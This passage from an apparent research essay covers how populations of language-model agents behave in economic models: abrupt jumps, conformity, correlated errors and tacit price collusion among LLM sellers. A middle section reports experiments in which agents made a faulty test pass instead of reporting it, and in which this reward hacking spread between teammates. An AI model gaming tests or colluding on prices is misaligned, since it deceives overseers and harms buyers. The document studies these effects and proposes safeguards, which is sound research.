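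| 6 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 18 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Whenever the bonus exceeded the peak payout, all 20 agents were at the target in every measured round. When the bonus was smaller, they usually gathered at or near the peak. Raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 against a peak payout of 8.4 had no effect, while cutting $g$ from 0.7 to 0.2 moved the agents to the target in all eight runs. Qian treats the two changes as equal in size, but the first raised the bonus by 0.5 and the second lowered the peak payout by 6, which is twelve times as much.

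When the bonus was between two thirds and three quarters of the peak, the outcome depended on the seed. Qian attributes this to chance early in the run. However, in all three conditions, the run that ended at the target used the same seed, and other seeds also led to similar positions across conditions. Something the seed fixes, perhaps the starting positions, probably mattered more than randomness in the model's choices. The three exceptions are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to three independent ones.

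### Jumps that any maximiser would make

Most of this result doesn't depend on language models. Twenty identical payoff-maximisers would also go to the target or the peak, whichever had the higher payoff. A dividend for being with others gives them another reason to gather in one place.

Populations respond gradually when their members differ. Leaving the dividend aside, suppose each agent adds a private value to the peak, with all values from −5 to +5 equally likely. With a peak of 8.4, a bonus of 6 leads 26 percent of agents to choose the target, and a bonus of 6.5 leads 31 percent to choose it. Each agent still switches abruptly, but at a different bonus. Agents that work for many principals might differ enough to produce this gradual response, though Qian's agents had identical objectives.

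The agents' tendency to stay put may be more specific to language models. With $g=2$, some populations stayed two or three positions from the peak, although each step towards it would have earned an agent 2 more. A single dividend of 1 can't explain that, but a dividend for each neighbour might, and it is unclear from Qian's description which one the agents received. Capability also matters, since the agents in an earlier attempt with a much smaller model scattered almost at random whatever the payoffs.

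Qian tested one frontier model in one stylised game, so the experiment doesn't prove that AI populations always jump. *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) found that when models inferred which box a ball came from, their choices fitted a smooth curve. The choices were more random at higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied.

Still, no solver that follows a gradient can handle a jump of this kind. If the program raises the bonus slightly and nobody moves, the gradient is zero and the search stops, even though a larger increase would bring everybody to the target. The simplest fix is to search over outcomes, as in Qian's grid, by trying widely separated settings and comparing where the population ends up.

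Another repair is to smooth the agents' choices in the model. In a quantal response equilibrium, which *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) defines for such agents, the probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\lambda U(a')}},$$

where $U$ is the expected payoff and $\lambda$ measures how sharply agents respond to it. Such an equilibrium exists for every $\lambda$, and as $\lambda$ grows it approaches ordinary equilibrium play. With $\lambda=1$ and a choice between only the target and the peak, raising the bonus from 6 to 6.5 increases the share at the target from 8 to 13 percent. The program now has a slope to follow. But Qian's agents did not move at all in that case, so the planner has to test the resulting rule on the real population.

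### Gradual agents in abrupt populations

Even if every agent responds smoothly, the population may not. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told an agent which of two opinions each of the others held and asked for its own. They did this for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. If $m$ runs from −1 (all others hold the second opinion) to 1 (all hold the first), the probability that an agent chooses the first is close to

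$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big\}.$$

Here $\beta$ measures conformity and $h$ measures the model's own leaning. With $\beta=2$ and $h=0.1$, an agent facing an evenly split population picks the first opinion 60 percent of the time, and this probability rises smoothly with $m$.

A large population settles where $m = \tanh[\beta(m+h)]$. With the same numbers, if more than 40 percent of agents start with the first opinion, about 99 percent end up with it. If fewer start with it, only 3 to 4 percent end up with it, even though every agent leans towards it. For the model Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs allowed two such outcomes.

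The population's behavior then depends on its history as well as its current incentives. De Marzo and colleagues took a population of 50 agents and added 35 that never changed their opinion. On one question, the population switched sides and did not switch back after the 35 had left. On another, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

When two outcomes are possible, the solver in the fixed-point step may find one and miss the other. The fix is to start the search from many different populations, find the tipping points between outcomes, and judge a policy by where it leaves the population. A planner might even benefit from there being two outcomes, because a temporary subsidy that pushes agents past a tipping point could have a permanent effect.

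Large-population equations can predict these outcomes, but how large the population must be varies. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied agents that meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same word. Chance determined which word won in small populations, but above a threshold size the same word always won. That threshold ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the pair of words.

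### Cheating that spreads

The next experiments cast doubt on both stable behaviour and independent luck. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass every test. Agents were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report a task that was impossible. Reward hacking here meant making the wrong test pass.

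Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, 7 percent of these agents cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record, where an automatic label marked code that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Models differed in how they reacted to the number of accepted cheats in view:

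| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

gpt-5.6-luna probably cheated often with no cheat in view because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

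Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred other agents from copying it. A note saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. This carryover largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

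Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the work of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. Cheating among the rest rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

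Copying can't explain all of this. About 21 of the 191 ordinary agents (11 percent) cheated, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours. In a separate test, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none cheated when the record was empty. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates are weak evidence of how often such episodes begin in ordinary use.

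Contagion makes the averaging step in solving the model invalid. If one accepted cheat can lead a whole team to cheat, some teams will have almost no cheaters and others will have almost only cheaters, even when the teams are large. The solver can fix this by adding what each agent has seen to its state, so that the model tracks exposure as it tracks wealth. When agents see only their neighbours, the model also needs the network, because the population average leaves out some of the information they respond to.

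The planner's extra term for a cheat is the harm from the further cheats it causes, so preventing cheats early is valuable. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the record already marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

### Errors that do not average out

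Agents can also go wrong together without seeing one another's work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models answer the same 1,000 questions. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. If the average correlation between two models' errors is $\rho$, then $N$ models are worth

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 2.18. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only 2.6.

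Other tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. Better models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more when both were wrong.

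These studies gave every model the same questions, but ten thousand agents each working on a different task may well make mostly independent mistakes. Correlation becomes a problem when agents react to the same thing, such as a price or a news report.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in which language models traded alongside random traders. When the models had accurate information about an asset's value, replacing random traders with models brought prices closer to that value. Every model then received commentary claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, with instructions to trade on the lower figure. In a market of only models, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders. Part of the difference is due to models following instructions, but some traders in a market of independent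 thinkers would have ignored those instructions.

In the request example, errors do more harm when all agents err in the same direction. With a toll of 1/3, each agent should send 1/3 of a request, but suppose each overestimates or underestimates the value of its first request by 0.3. If half overestimate it and half underestimate it, the average rate stays at 1/3 and the payoff, including returned tolls, falls from 0.167 to 0.122. If they all err in the same direction and each expects the others to send 1/3, everyone sends either 0.633 or 0.033, and the payoff is 0.032 in both cases.

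The model can handle a shared error by treating it as an aggregate shock, like a recession in the Krusell-Smith economy. Given the shock, the remaining errors are independent and average out as before, and the planner's rule can depend on the shock. If all agents overvalue their requests by 0.3, an operator that detects this in time can raise the toll by 0.3 and restore the full payoff of 0.167. No single toll can correct independent errors, because some agents overvalue their requests while others undervalue them.

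### Copies that get in each other's way

In some problems, agents do best by choosing differently from one another. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested people and 16 language models on open questions, such as naming a city. When pairs earned a reward for matching, copies of one model gave the same answer 72 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for people. When the reward was for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for people. This comparison with people is better evidence than Qian's jump of something peculiar to language models.

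A solver may assume that identical agents randomise between two equally good options, so that half of them choose each one at the fixed point. Language models may never reach that split. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reviews earlier work in which simulated travellers kept switching between two identical routes, so traffic kept oscillating around the equilibrium.

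Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, studied a game in which agents win by choosing the less popular of two sides. Suppose weaker models choose one side with probability $\tfrac12+\epsilon$, and stronger models notice and choose the other with probability $q$. The stronger models lose their advantage once their share of the population exceeds

$$f^* = \frac{2\epsilon}{2\epsilon+2q-1}.$$

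With $\epsilon=0.1$ and $q=0.8$, this is a quarter. Beyond that point, the stronger models themselves form the crowd. In an infinite population their advantage abruptly becomes an equally large loss, while with 11 agents it declines gradually. A larger population can make a jump sharper because chance smooths it out less.

A pilot with 11 agents roughly fitted this pattern. One copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro had a small and uncertain edge over the weaker Flash-Lite, but six copies did worse than their weaker opponents. Chong and colleagues then gave each agent a private random number to help it choose differently from the others. In theory, this works if agents randomise more as the stronger model becomes more common. In the pilot, the random numbers didn't restore the edge, and few choices followed them.

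Ballestero and colleagues got more varied answers by pairing different models, assigning personas or raising the temperature, but people were better at diverging than the models, even at extreme temperatures. Where agents share a platform, a more reliable fix would be for the platform to assign sides by lot, so that the planner needs agents to follow an assignment instead of inventing one.

### Sellers who keep prices high

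The assumption that agents are small can fail because some of them grow. In another part of Qian's study, three agents bet against one another for 40 rounds. All three observed the same fact, one perfectly, one through a sensor that was wrong 10 percent of the time, and one through a sensor that was wrong 25 percent of the time. In theory, the best-informed agent's wealth grows about 38 percent per round relative to that of the second-best-informed agent. In all five runs, the best-informed agent ended up with at least 99.9 percent of the money. A solver that starts with small agents must therefore keep checking their size.

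Agents also aren't small if there are only a few of them. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four language-model sellers in a simulated market for 200 periods and didn't let them communicate. Each unit costs 1 to produce. The price is 1.33 if each seller maximises its own profit in a single round, and 2.05 if they maximise joint profit. A seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34, so each seller has an incentive to undercut high prices.

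| Models in the market | Share of possible collusive gain | Average price | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72% | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | 24% | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | −15% | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 of 20 |

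The GPT sellers didn't compete either. Their prices drifted above the level that would have maximised joint profit, so both sellers and buyers lost. Lee used each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently. Lee also cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose after both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

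More sellers can bring a market back close to price-taking. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 and found prices 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. Four sellers may not be enough with other models. Prices in Lee's DeepSeek markets were about 13 percent above the single-round price, close to Keppo and colleagues' 11 percent, but prices in the Claude markets were 44 percent above it.

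The way a company deploys a model also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a new price every period and saw their rivals' past prices. Prices fell towards the competitive level when the agents instead worked from summaries of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices to draw from. Some mixed markets never settled, because one seller kept setting a high price and another repeatedly undercut it.

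The solvers build in price-taking at the gradient step, which holds prices fixed. The first repair is to solve a game with a finite number of players, in which each seller accounts for its own effect on prices. In Lee's market, this gives the single-round price of 1.33 for four sellers and about 1.47 for two. But it doesn't predict collusion, which depends on how sellers expect their rivals to react later. In a repeated game, many price levels can be equilibria, and we can't tell from theory alone which one a particular group of agents will reach. A regulator would have to run the actual models under each candidate rule, as Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did with their governance graph.

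The same tendency can be useful when agents share a resource instead of selling to customers. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents dividing network capacity tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and presented the game as one everyone could gain from. If the agents in the request example already cooperated, they would send the optimal 1/3 without a toll. If the full toll of 1/3 were then added and they treated it as a cost, they would cut their rate to 0.222, and the total payoff would fall from 0.167 to 0.148.
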